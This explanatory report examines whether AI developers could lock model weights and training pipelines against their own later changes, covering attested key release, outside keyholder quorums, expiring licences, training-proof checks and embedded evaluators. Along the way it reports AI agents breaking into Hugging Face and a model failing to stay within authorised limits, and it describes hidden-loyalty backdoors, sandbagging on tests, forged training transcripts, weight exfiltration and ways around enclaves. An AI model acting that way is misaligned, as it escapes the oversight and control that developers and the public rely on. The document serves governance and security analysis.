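None of this limits what the operator does with its model. Meta publishes fingerprints of its models and of the standing instructions it gives them, but shows the contents only to outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The public can therefore see that Meta has changed a model or its instructions, but not what the change does. Changed instructions could also affect privacy. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe how the model could write a summary containing a link that would send the conversation to someone else if the user tapped it. They thought Meta could not do this secretly, because the change would show up in the attestation.

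In 2026 Apple replaced its models with new ones built using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and said that PCC's core requirements "remain exactly the same". Those requirements cover who can see a request and which software handles it, so Apple could switch models without changing them.

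## Could a finished model's weights be locked against their developer?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further to change its behavior. Apple, Google and Meta built cloud services that keep their staff from reading customers' requests, but each company can still change its model whenever it likes. To give up that power, a developer would need to put the weights in a vault like Apple's, where the hardware runs the model under fixed rules and never returns the weights.

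The size of the weights is not an obstacle while they are in storage. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills a terabyte, which is far too big to keep in an HSM. But the developer can encrypt the file with a 32-byte key and keep only the key in the HSM, as WhatsApp does with backups. The encrypted file can stay on an ordinary server, where it is useless to anyone without the key.

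A model's weights are hard to keep encrypted while it runs, because it uses them for every word it generates. A backup, by contrast, can stay encrypted until its owner loses a phone. Computing on the encrypted weights would be too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI servers, cites one system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take more than half an hour.

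A practical design therefore has to decrypt the whole terabyte of weights inside the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. If each accelerator had 200 gigabytes of memory, at least five would be needed to hold the weights, and a popular service would run many such groups at once.

### Releasing the key only to approved code

The nearest design to a vault for weights is in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Their design uses remote attestation to decide which machines get the key:

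1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, which could be an HSM.
2. A server fetches the encrypted weights and starts an enclave with a small loading program inside.
3. The enclave makes a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public one to the key service with an attestation of the code it is running.
4. The key service checks the attestation against its policy. If the code is approved, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
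5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.

A key store requires the customer to know a PIN, whereas this lock requires the program to have an approved fingerprint, so its protection depends on who writes the list of approved fingerprints. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account with a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the key service's policy to allow himself to decrypt them, and reads them. The developer's own managers could do the same at any time.

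Moving the key service into the enclave would make this harder, because the enclave would generate the key itself and never release it. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of a machine that has to stay on. If that machine shut down, the developer could lose its model. Signal accepts a similar risk with its customers' secrets.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs mostly want to protect the weights from cloud companies, customers and thieves, but they briefly consider hiding a dangerous model's weights from the developer itself. The developer could train the model on well-guarded ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copy as soon as it had made the encrypted one, or it could do the training inside an enclave too. They leave the details of enclave training to others. They also don't cover backups, though they note that an insecure backup could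 defeat the arrangement.

### Theft, missing safeguards and alteration

A lock on weights can serve three aims. It can stop someone from stealing the model, stop anyone from running it without approved safeguards (such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons), or stop the developer from altering it.

Most of the work so far is about preventing theft. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, proposed accelerators that can prove they are genuine, and weights that stay encrypted until an accelerator loads them, which was one of six measures according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable governments.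 SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years, partly because suitable hardware for decrypting weights did not yet exist.

Another defence against theft relies on the size of the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to its weights and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, calls for hardware to enforce such a limit. It does not set a figure, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, for example, would allow about 25,000 tokens of text out each second, while a terabyte of weights would take nearly four months to leave.

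The speed limit does not protect the key, which is only 32 bytes and would get out in an instant. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that encrypted weights can be stored with less protection than the enclave. A thief who had already copied the weights from that storage would need only the key. A developer that relies on the speed limit therefore has to guard the encrypted copies closely as well.

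The draft standard also requires two people to approve operations on the weights, and suggests splitting the necessary secret between them. Both can be employees, so this requirement, like a quorum of administrator cards, does not bind the company. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes "malicious modification" among the threats that a national security programme should address, but the concern is attackers changing a model, so a developer retraining its own would not count.

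The second aim, enforcing safeguards, is central to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. That processor would monitor everything going in and out and could block the chip. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets. A developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only on particular devices with its safeguards on, and could then send it to a customer or country the developer did not fully trust.

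Such devices could also bind the developer if someone else controlled their rules. Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from the chip's owner setting the rules alone to a quorum of governments setting them.

Locking the original weights would not stop a developer from running an altered copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with any model, because it would seldom need changing. But a developer could retrain a copy of the model, encrypt it with another key and run it with the same program, whose fingerprint would not change. To prevent this, the program would also have to check a hash of the weights, and customers' devices or the chips would have to reject any other model. The check would also need to cover the model's standing instructions and any adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour.

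A different approach needs no special hardware. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting a model between organisations so that none could run or train it without the others.

| Proposal | Theft | Use without safeguards | Alteration by the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, encrypted weights | Yes | No | No | Proposed in 2024 |
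| Anthropic, two-person access and limits on outgoing data | Yes | No | No | In use since 2025 |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, attested key release | Yes | If the approved code includes them | Only if it can't change the policy and the code checks the weights | Design |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft security standard | Yes | Not a main aim | No | Draft |
| Petrie and colleagues, chips that enforce rules | Yes | Yes | If outsiders control the rules | Proposed |
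| Martic and colleagues, split model | Partly | If another holder insists on them | If another holder refuses | Tested on small models |

### What exists so far

Companies already sell some of the parts for such a lock. Nvidia's H100 accelerators can decrypt data inside themselves and attest to what they are running. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers a service that runs its models in enclaves. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a separate Intel service checks the attestation, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere for that check. The service protects what customers send to the model but does not restrict what Cohere does with its weights.

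Support from other chips is uneven. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reported from an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs did not yet have this kind of protection. A month later Anthropic became the first leading developer to partner with all three of the clouds run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer in that position would have to make the lock work on several kinds of chip or stop using some of them.

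It is unclear whether Anthropic runs Claude on the design it published with Pattern Labs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post from late 2025, put the chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch services of this kind by mid-2027 at roughly 70%, which suggests that neither had done so yet.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. They find gaps even in Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Blackwell relies on an enclave in the server's main processor to keep its memory private and check its code, and Nvidia does not claim to protect it from physical attacks. A developer could mount a physical attack such as TEE.fail on any machine it owns.

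Current chips also can't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. An accelerator might be allowed to copy a block of numbers, multiply it by another and send out a result. Each step is harmless in normal use, but an attacker could choose the order and the numbers so that the steps together send out the weights. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to join many small operations into one large program that experts have checked.

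No chip yet enforces rules the way Petrie and colleagues propose. They expect the physical security and verification methods to take several years.

### Why weights are harder to lock up than backup keys

People rarely need a backup key, but a working model's weights are in use day and night on many machines. Each of those machines has to keep the weights from the people who run it.

Unless the developer trained the model in sealed hardware, it also had the weights in readable form before it locked them up, so someone has to confirm that it kept no copy. Apple had to account for a few smartcards, while a developer would have to account for its backups, test servers and rented machines in several clouds. The draft standard's lead author said in a talk, *Security*, that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

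Each of Petrie and colleagues' devices could keep a signed record of where it had sent a model. If a developer had used only such devices from the start of training, the records could show that the weights had never left the devices. For a model trained on today's chips, outsiders would have only the developer's word and whatever they could find by searching.

Even a developer that destroyed every other copy of the weights would still know how to make a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's memories. People can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. An HSM can hold a key to the weights, but it can't lock up knowledge that is spread so widely.

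How much it matters that the developer could train another model depends on what it has promised. Training another model doesn't break a promise to customers that a particular model will keep behaving as it did when they tested it, as long as they can tell the two apart. But if the developer promised to give up a dangerous capability, a substitute that has it defeats the purpose. The substitute would take time and money, but probably less than the original, since the developer would know what had worked.

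Losing the weights would also do far more harm than losing a backup key. A developer that locked up its only copy would risk losing a product that had taken months to train, so its managers would have good reason to keep an unlocked spare.

The last difficulty is that models have faults, and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. The developer can fix a separate filter by getting a new version onto the approved list. But fixing a fault in the weights usually requires retraining, which a lock against alteration prevents.

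### Keyholders outside the company

A developer could address some of this by sharing control with other organisations. Suppose it splits the key to the weights as Juicebox splits a secret, keeps one share and gives one to each of three outside keyholders. An enclave needs the developer's share and any two of the others to rebuild the key. Each keyholder's HSM independently checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts its share so that only the enclave can read it. The whole key exists only inside approved enclaves, and the developer can't approve new code alone.

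The HSMs could automatically answer routine requests, such as those from a restarting server. People would have to decide only when the developer wanted to change the approved code. This avoids much of the trouble that Bellovin and others saw in a vault for the police, where officials would have needed the key for case after case.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an outside organisation runs a key service protected only by software rules, it can decrypt the weights once it obtains the encrypted file. Splitting the key also addresses this risk, because in the arrangement above even all three outsiders together would lack the developer's share.

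Splitting the model itself, as Martic and colleagues propose, would give the other organisations control over every step. In their example, Alice holds the model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation. In training, Bob then sends back the corrections for Alice's layer. Neither can run or train the model alone. Martic and colleagues suggested this because the alternatives were too slow for large models. Each multiplication took more than 1,000 times as long on encrypted numbers, and more than 24 times as long when several parties computed on secret shares.

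The weakness is that someone with most of a model may be able to retrain the missing part. The researchers measured how hard this was by comparing the cost of recovering the model's original performance with the cost of training it in the first place:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{expected cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of original training}}$$

The retraining cost here is the cost of the fastest available method. A hardness of 1 means the attacker might as well start again. At 0.1, completing a model that cost $100 million would cost $10 million. The experiments, on image recognition and game-playing models, could only set an upper limit on the hardness, because someone might find a faster method.

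The results are discouraging for anyone who wants to bind a developer. The number of missing weights made little difference, so handing over a larger part would not necessarily help. Models with residual connections, which let data skip past layers, were easier to complete, and today's large language models have them. Game-playing models were harder to complete because the attacker lacked recordings of the trained model playing, which a developer could have kept. The experiments are old and did not include language models, but the developer is the attacker best equipped to replace missing weights by retraining, a method that can't recover a missing share of an encryption key.

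Several kinds of organisation could hold the shares. Cloudflare already signs fingerprints for Meta, and Intel checks attestations for Cohere's customers, so companies can do the routine work. But both depend on business from technology companies and might be reluctant to refuse a large customer. A government institute could refuse more easily, but would answer to ministers who might want the model for themselves. Any one government would find it harder to control keyholders in different countries. Universities or charities might be more independent, but few have experience guarding something foreign intelligence services want to steal.

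A keyholder could build the approved program from source code and compare fingerprints, confirm from a hash that the weights had not changed, or test the model without seeing the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried this last check in an enclave, with help from OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. The setup was meant to hide the institute's questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation itself took less than two hours. The trial used public biology questions and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, so neither side had a real secret at stake. The method has yet to scale to the largest models.

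Passing a test is limited evidence that a model lacks dangerous skills, because a developer could train it to do badly on tests of those skills. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests withstand this as a very difficult open problem. A keyholder also can't see what people do with the model's answers. The chip does the same calculation whether someone is looking for flaws in a computer system to repair them or to exploit them.

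Customers might also want proof that an answer came from the approved model. A zero-knowledge proof could show this mathematically without revealing the weights, but producing one slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Enclaves are much faster but require customers to trust the chip's maker.

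In the draft standard, accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so a developer that buys its chips from Nvidia can't change the firmware itself. But some developers design their own chips. Google designs its TPUs, and OpenAI planned to start using accelerators it had designed with Broadcom by the end of 2026. If such a developer held the firmware signing key, it could change the hardware meant to restrain it, and requiring the keyholders' approval would do little to stop it. The keyholders would have to inspect the chips and share control of that key too.

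Developers have shown little sign of wanting to share such control. In its security policy for projects with foreign governments, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access "without our direct approval". The draft security standard lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, although Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance.

### Withdrawal without alteration

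A developer that can't alter a faulty model still needs a way to stop it. The keyholders could keep the power to withdraw the model from use without anyone being able to change it secretly.

One way to do this is with a licence that expires. Suppose there are five keyholders and a chip will run the model only if at least three have signed a licence in the past 30 days. If three refuse to renew it, the chip stops when the licence runs out. Petrie and colleagues explain in a footnote that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chip's owner could block a command to stop, because they control what reaches the chip, but they couldn't forge the keyholders' signatures. The chip would also need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

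Changing the weights could require signatures from all five keyholders, so any one of them could prevent it, while ending the model's use could require only three. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for different groups to approve different kinds of change, so this arrangement should be possible.

With a 30-day licence, a dangerous model could keep running for up to 30 days after the keyholders decided to stop it. A one-day licence would cut that delay to a day at most, but a brief failure at three of the keyholders could then shut down a service that millions of people relied on.

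Keyholders could also destroy their shares of the key. Once too few shares were left, nobody could decrypt the stored weights again. But machines already running the model would have the weights in memory, so they would keep running until the licence expired. The keyholders also could not reverse the destruction if the reported fault turned out to be minor.

Expiring licences solve part of the repair problem, because a developer could take a faulty model out of service and offer customers an older one or a replacement. Key store operators do much the same when they retire a fleet. But if the developer can release new models without approval, it can get around the ban on alteration by calling an altered model new. Requiring the keyholders to approve every new model would prevent this, but they would then have to judge each repair, including urgent ones, and share the blame for any delay.

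A government could also press them to withhold a licence from a developer it disliked, or from users in a particular country. Petrie and colleagues consider guaranteeing that chips will always run certain approved models, even without a licence. This would protect users from arbitrary shutdowns, but the researchers warn that people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. A model with this guarantee could not then be withdrawn.

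A ban on altering the weights might not last. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions of their chips could restrict what future updates do. To make the ban permanent, engineers would have to define forbidden changes precisely and put the definition in firmware that nobody could correct. Otherwise, a unanimous vote of the keyholders could remove the ban. The developer would then be bound by the difficulty of persuading or coercing every keyholder, whereas Apple says it has no cards left for anyone to demand.

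A more modest option is for the chip's owner to accept a rule for a fixed period, say six months, with no way to cancel it early. Other people could check that the rule was in force. A developer that meant to continue could renew it well before it expired, so customers would have notice if it did not. A company that expects to find faults may accept this more readily than permanently destroying its means of making changes.

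These rules apply only inside the hardware that enforces them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists ways around them, such as extracting a model from the protected devices or stockpiling chips that lack the mechanism. An outsider would have to steal the weights and find enough chips to run them, but a developer may already have both.

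## Could a training pipeline be locked against its developer?

A developer that locked one model's weights could still train another model. To give up that power too, it would have to lock its training pipeline, which is the code, data, instructions and machines that produce or change a model's weights.

Apple could destroy the cards needed to change its HSMs' firmware because a backup key never needs to change and the rule that guards it hardly ever does. A training pipeline, however, is only useful if it can run again with something changed. If a developer froze every part, the next run would produce roughly the model it already had. A workable lock would have to fix some parts in place, let others vary, and distinguish good changes from bad ones. An HSM can enforce a limit of ten wrong guesses by counting them, but no chip can check whether a training run follows a rule like "Don't train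 the model to favour its owner".

### The change to Grok's prompt

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt contains standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. After the change, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

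xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* listed. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Engadget added that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

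The review was a rule that somebody with the right access could ignore, much like a guess limit on an ordinary server. The extra checks may stop another employee from bypassing review, but xAI runs them, so they don't restrain xAI. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders more, although a file on GitHub doesn't prove that Grok is using it. Meta's cloud service for WhatsApp addresses this problem by attesting to a fingerprint of its instructions. Outsiders also have only xAI's word that nobody senior had approved the change.

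Even so, a prompt is about the easiest part of an AI system to inspect. Anyone can read it, and the company can restore the old one in minutes. This change was also clumsy enough that users noticed it almost at once. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. An insider who tampered with training instead might produce a model that behaved normally nearly all the time, and the company would have to retrain it to undo the damage.

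### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that the leaders of an AI project could train its models to be secretly loyal to them. For example, a military robot could pass its security tests and later take part in a coup. They also warn that heads of government or the armed forces could openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, and that a few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In each case, someone seizing power would need far fewer human supporters than in the past.

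To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. They also want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one provider's models had a hidden loyalty, the others' might not share it.

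A lock on finished weights would not help against a loyalty already in them, and would make it harder to remove. Internal reviews are also weak here, because the people under suspicion may appoint the reviewers. Outsiders would need some way to find out what went into a model, and preferably a way to keep the wrong thing out.

### Checking a developer's account of its training

One approach is for the developer to prove which data and code produced its model. The idea began in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way to settle who owned a model. The owner keeps a transcript of the training run, which a thief who has only the finished weights would lack. The transcript contains the data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

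To test a transcript, a verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$. It starts from the earlier one, trains on the listed data and gets its own result, $\hat{W}_i$. This never matches $W_i$ exactly, because tiny variations in how chips do the arithmetic make every run slightly different. The verifier therefore divides the gap between the two results by the average distance that the two runs moved:

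$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

A small error suggests that the segment is genuine.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. Training normally starts from random weights, but someone could choose "random" weights already close to the finished model's and invent a short, plausible training path from one to the other. They could also make up training examples that pushed the weights in whatever direction they wanted. Re-running segments of the faked training would give the expected result, even though the real model had come from different data.

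*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder version of the problem. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, so proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgeries that cost less than an honest run. A developer hiding what it trained on might be willing to spend much more on a forgery than an honest run would cost.

The first defence is to make the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then can't choose either one later to support a false account of the training.

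The second uses a habit of the models themselves. A model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text, and the loss is usually a little lower on text the model has just seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the researchers define

$$\text{memorisation}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If a model's loss averages 3.0 on unseen text and is 2.8 on an example, its memorisation of that example is 0.2. In experiments, memorisation of each batch was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, and then faded. A checkpoint that the developer made up or took from a different run would not show this pattern.

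The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer secretly skipped. It measures how much memorisation rose between two checkpoints for each declared example and for unseen text. Suppose its benchmark is the range containing the lowest tenth of the rises for unseen text. If the developer skipped all the declared data, about 10% of the declared examples should also fall in that range. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them (2% divided by 10%). The verifier needs only a sample of the data for this test, so it can test every segment and reserve the compute-intensive re-runs for suspicious ones.

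Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the practical attacks published at the time and added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. They tested small models, mainly GPT-2 and the Pythia family, and the largest in their main plots had a billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging, but a leading developer's model may be hundreds of times larger than those.

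These tools would probably not catch a careful insider planting a hidden loyalty. The researchers say a check that uses little compute is almost certain to miss a false account of the training data that is wrong about only a few examples. The estimate above detects declared data that was left out of training, but the insider would be adding undeclared data. Re-running the segment he tampered with could expose the addition if it moved the weights by more than the ordinary variation between chips. However, a verifier who re-ran ten of 1,000 segments at random would have only a 1% chance of including that segment.

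He might not need to lie about the data, because a large training set contains more text than anyone can read. He could include the harmful examples in the declared data and give the verifier an accurate transcript.

Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a program called the reward code scores each attempt so that training can encourage the high-scoring ones. Because the data comes from the model's own attempts, the transcript would also have to include those attempts and the reward code. Somebody would then have to work out what behaviour the code actually rewarded.

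The developer also has to trust the verifier with its training data and weights. Because a transcript is evidence about a run that has already happened, it may deter a developer from cheating but doesn't make cheating impossible.

### Attested evaluation and attested training

An enclave could produce this evidence without showing anyone the developer's secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for testing finished models. As in Anthropic's trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute, the auditor doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the test questions, which it could otherwise train the model to answer. Their system works in three steps:

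1. The developer can compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the smaller version.
2. The developer and the auditor each check an enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the model, the test and the score, which goes into a transparency log.
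3. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded is the one in the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement that ties the answer to the model and its score.

A developer therefore can't have one model tested and quietly serve another, as long as its customers check the statements.

The University of Cambridge researchers tried this on the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight to fit in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The last column of this table shows the general knowledge scores.

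| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 16-bit model on an accelerator, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave barely affected speed but roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the penalty came from using an ordinary processor instead of an accelerator. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of an accelerator, but by their own prices that figure excludes the enclave, and the full system costs about 48 times as much as an accelerator. They expect a version on accelerators with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one. They noted in mid-2025 that this protection did not extend across several accelerators,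 and the largest models need more than one.

An attested score can't show that the test would have exposed a loyalty the model's developer had carefully hidden. Compression adds a little more doubt, because a rare behaviour in the full model might not appear in the compressed one.

Schnabl and colleagues tested evaluation rather than training, but their compression step already changes a model's weights inside an enclave and produces a signed record of the change. They write that the same step could accommodate fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The enclave would hash the old weights, the training code and the data, run the training, and sign a statement linking all three inputs to the new weights. A chain of these statements could connect a base model to the version customers use.

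This would be much stronger evidence than a transcript. An undeclared example would change the hash of the data, so the insider could not add even one undetected, and nobody would have to re-run anything. He could still hide it in the declared data. The developer would own or rent the machines, so it could also attack the hardware. In 2025, physical attacks extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers. An attestation is also equally valid for good and bad training code.

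### A quorum for changes to training

Someone would therefore have to approve the code before it ran. Software companies already ask a second engineer to review most changes, and the draft security standard for AI developers requires two people to approve operations on weights. As at xAI, though, these approvers work for the company and follow its own procedure.

Hardware could enforce a broader quorum. It would build on the arrangement in which a model's weights stay encrypted and outside keyholders share the key. Most improvements start from an existing model, so whoever controls the key to that model can control how it changes. A change might go like this:

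1. An engineer proposes new training instructions or reward code.
2. A computer hashes the complete package, including the code, the instructions, the settings and the data.
3. The members of the quorum examine the package, and those who approve it sign the hash with keys in their own HSMs.
4. The key service counts the signatures and checks that the training machines have loaded exactly this package. It then releases the key to the old weights.
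5. The machines train the model, encrypt the new weights and sign a record of what they did.

Suppose there are five members, two from the developer and three from outside, and any four can approve a change. The developer then needs at least two outsiders to agree. The outsiders can't change the model alone, and work can continue if one of them is ill or refuses without good reason.

This would have prevented a change like the one to Grok if the same rule had covered prompts, because the edited prompt would have had a different hash and no signatures. It would also make a hidden loyalty harder to plant, since people the project's leaders didn't employ would have to approve the training package. It wouldn't stop the developer from training a new model from scratch on other machines. Preventing that would require chips that block unapproved training.

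The bigger problem is that a training pipeline contains too much to review. A key ceremony ends with one small program that several experts can study for weeks. A training pipeline has far more code, plus more data than anyone can read, and researchers change it constantly. If the members had to approve every experiment, the company could hardly do research. If they approved only the final runs, or only changes to the reward code and the written instructions, an insider would put his change somewhere else.

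An investigation in 2026 gives some idea of the difficulty. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site and went through the records. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They were studying a single past incident, but a quorum would have to do this sort of work continuously while engineers waited for the answer.

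Reviewers who used AI to do the reading would also have to check where that AI came from. If they used the developer's own model to look for hidden loyalties in its successor, and that model already had a hidden loyalty, it could help conceal one in the successor.

### Retraining as repair

Developers use training to fix faults in a model's weights, but they might also introduce faults through it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly planned to train the base model further.

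If OpenAI had bound itself never to change its training, it would have had to release the faulty model or throw it away. Requiring a quorum's approval would have allowed the repair but slowed it. For an unreleased model, the delay mostly costs the company money. A fault in a model already in use is more urgent, but the developer could withdraw the model without anyone's permission while the quorum members study the repair.

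The members would still come under pressure. A developer that is losing customers every day will want their signatures quickly and will usually have a good argument. A repair also makes it easy to hide another change. Teaching a model to stay within its authorised limits requires examples of who may authorise what, and a few of those could give one person more authority than everybody else. Reviewers would have to spot those few among thousands of useful corrections.

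These problems probably rule out requiring a quorum for every change. A developer could instead start by requiring one for edits to parts that are short and rarely change, such as the written description of how a model should behave, and exempt ordinary experiments.

### Could embedded evaluators hold a share?

The outside members would need to know the pipeline well, and two developers have begun letting outsiders in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Among other things, he proposed that each leading company take in a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines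 as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access.

Anthropic chose its first evaluator within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will be able to watch models in training and follow the decisions that govern how Anthropic builds them. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

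OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which offer access to checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will test is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. This is close to testing for hidden loyalties but not the same, because a model secretly loyal to the head of the company might be doing exactly what its developer intended.

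The assessors have less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

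Both companies describe evaluators who look, test and report. Approving a training run would be a different job, and the present arrangements suit it badly. The companies choose the evaluators, and a quorum member wouldn't constrain a developer much if the developer could replace him for refusing. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it has said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. A keyholder would need at least that much independence, and a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short.

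Even outside evaluators' right to publish has been hard to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could say, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Companies this cautious about what evaluators publish are unlikely to give outsiders a veto soon.

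An evaluator that approved changes would also be auditing its own decisions. If METR approved a training run and later found a fault in the model, it would have a reason to play the fault down. Separate organisations could do the two jobs, but few have the necessary skills.

A smaller role might suit embedded evaluators better. Their signature could mean only that they had received a complete copy of the training package, not that they thought it was safe. The key service would not start a run without this signature. The copy could stay on a secure machine in the developer's building, so trade secrets would not have to leave. Nobody would have to read the whole package before training began, so an urgent repair could go ahead within minutes.

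The developer could still train whatever it liked on those machines, but not in secret. If a model later behaved strangely, the evaluators could go back to the exact code and data that had produced it. An insider who planted a hidden loyalty in a model would have to leave the evidence with people he didn't control, who might later find it.
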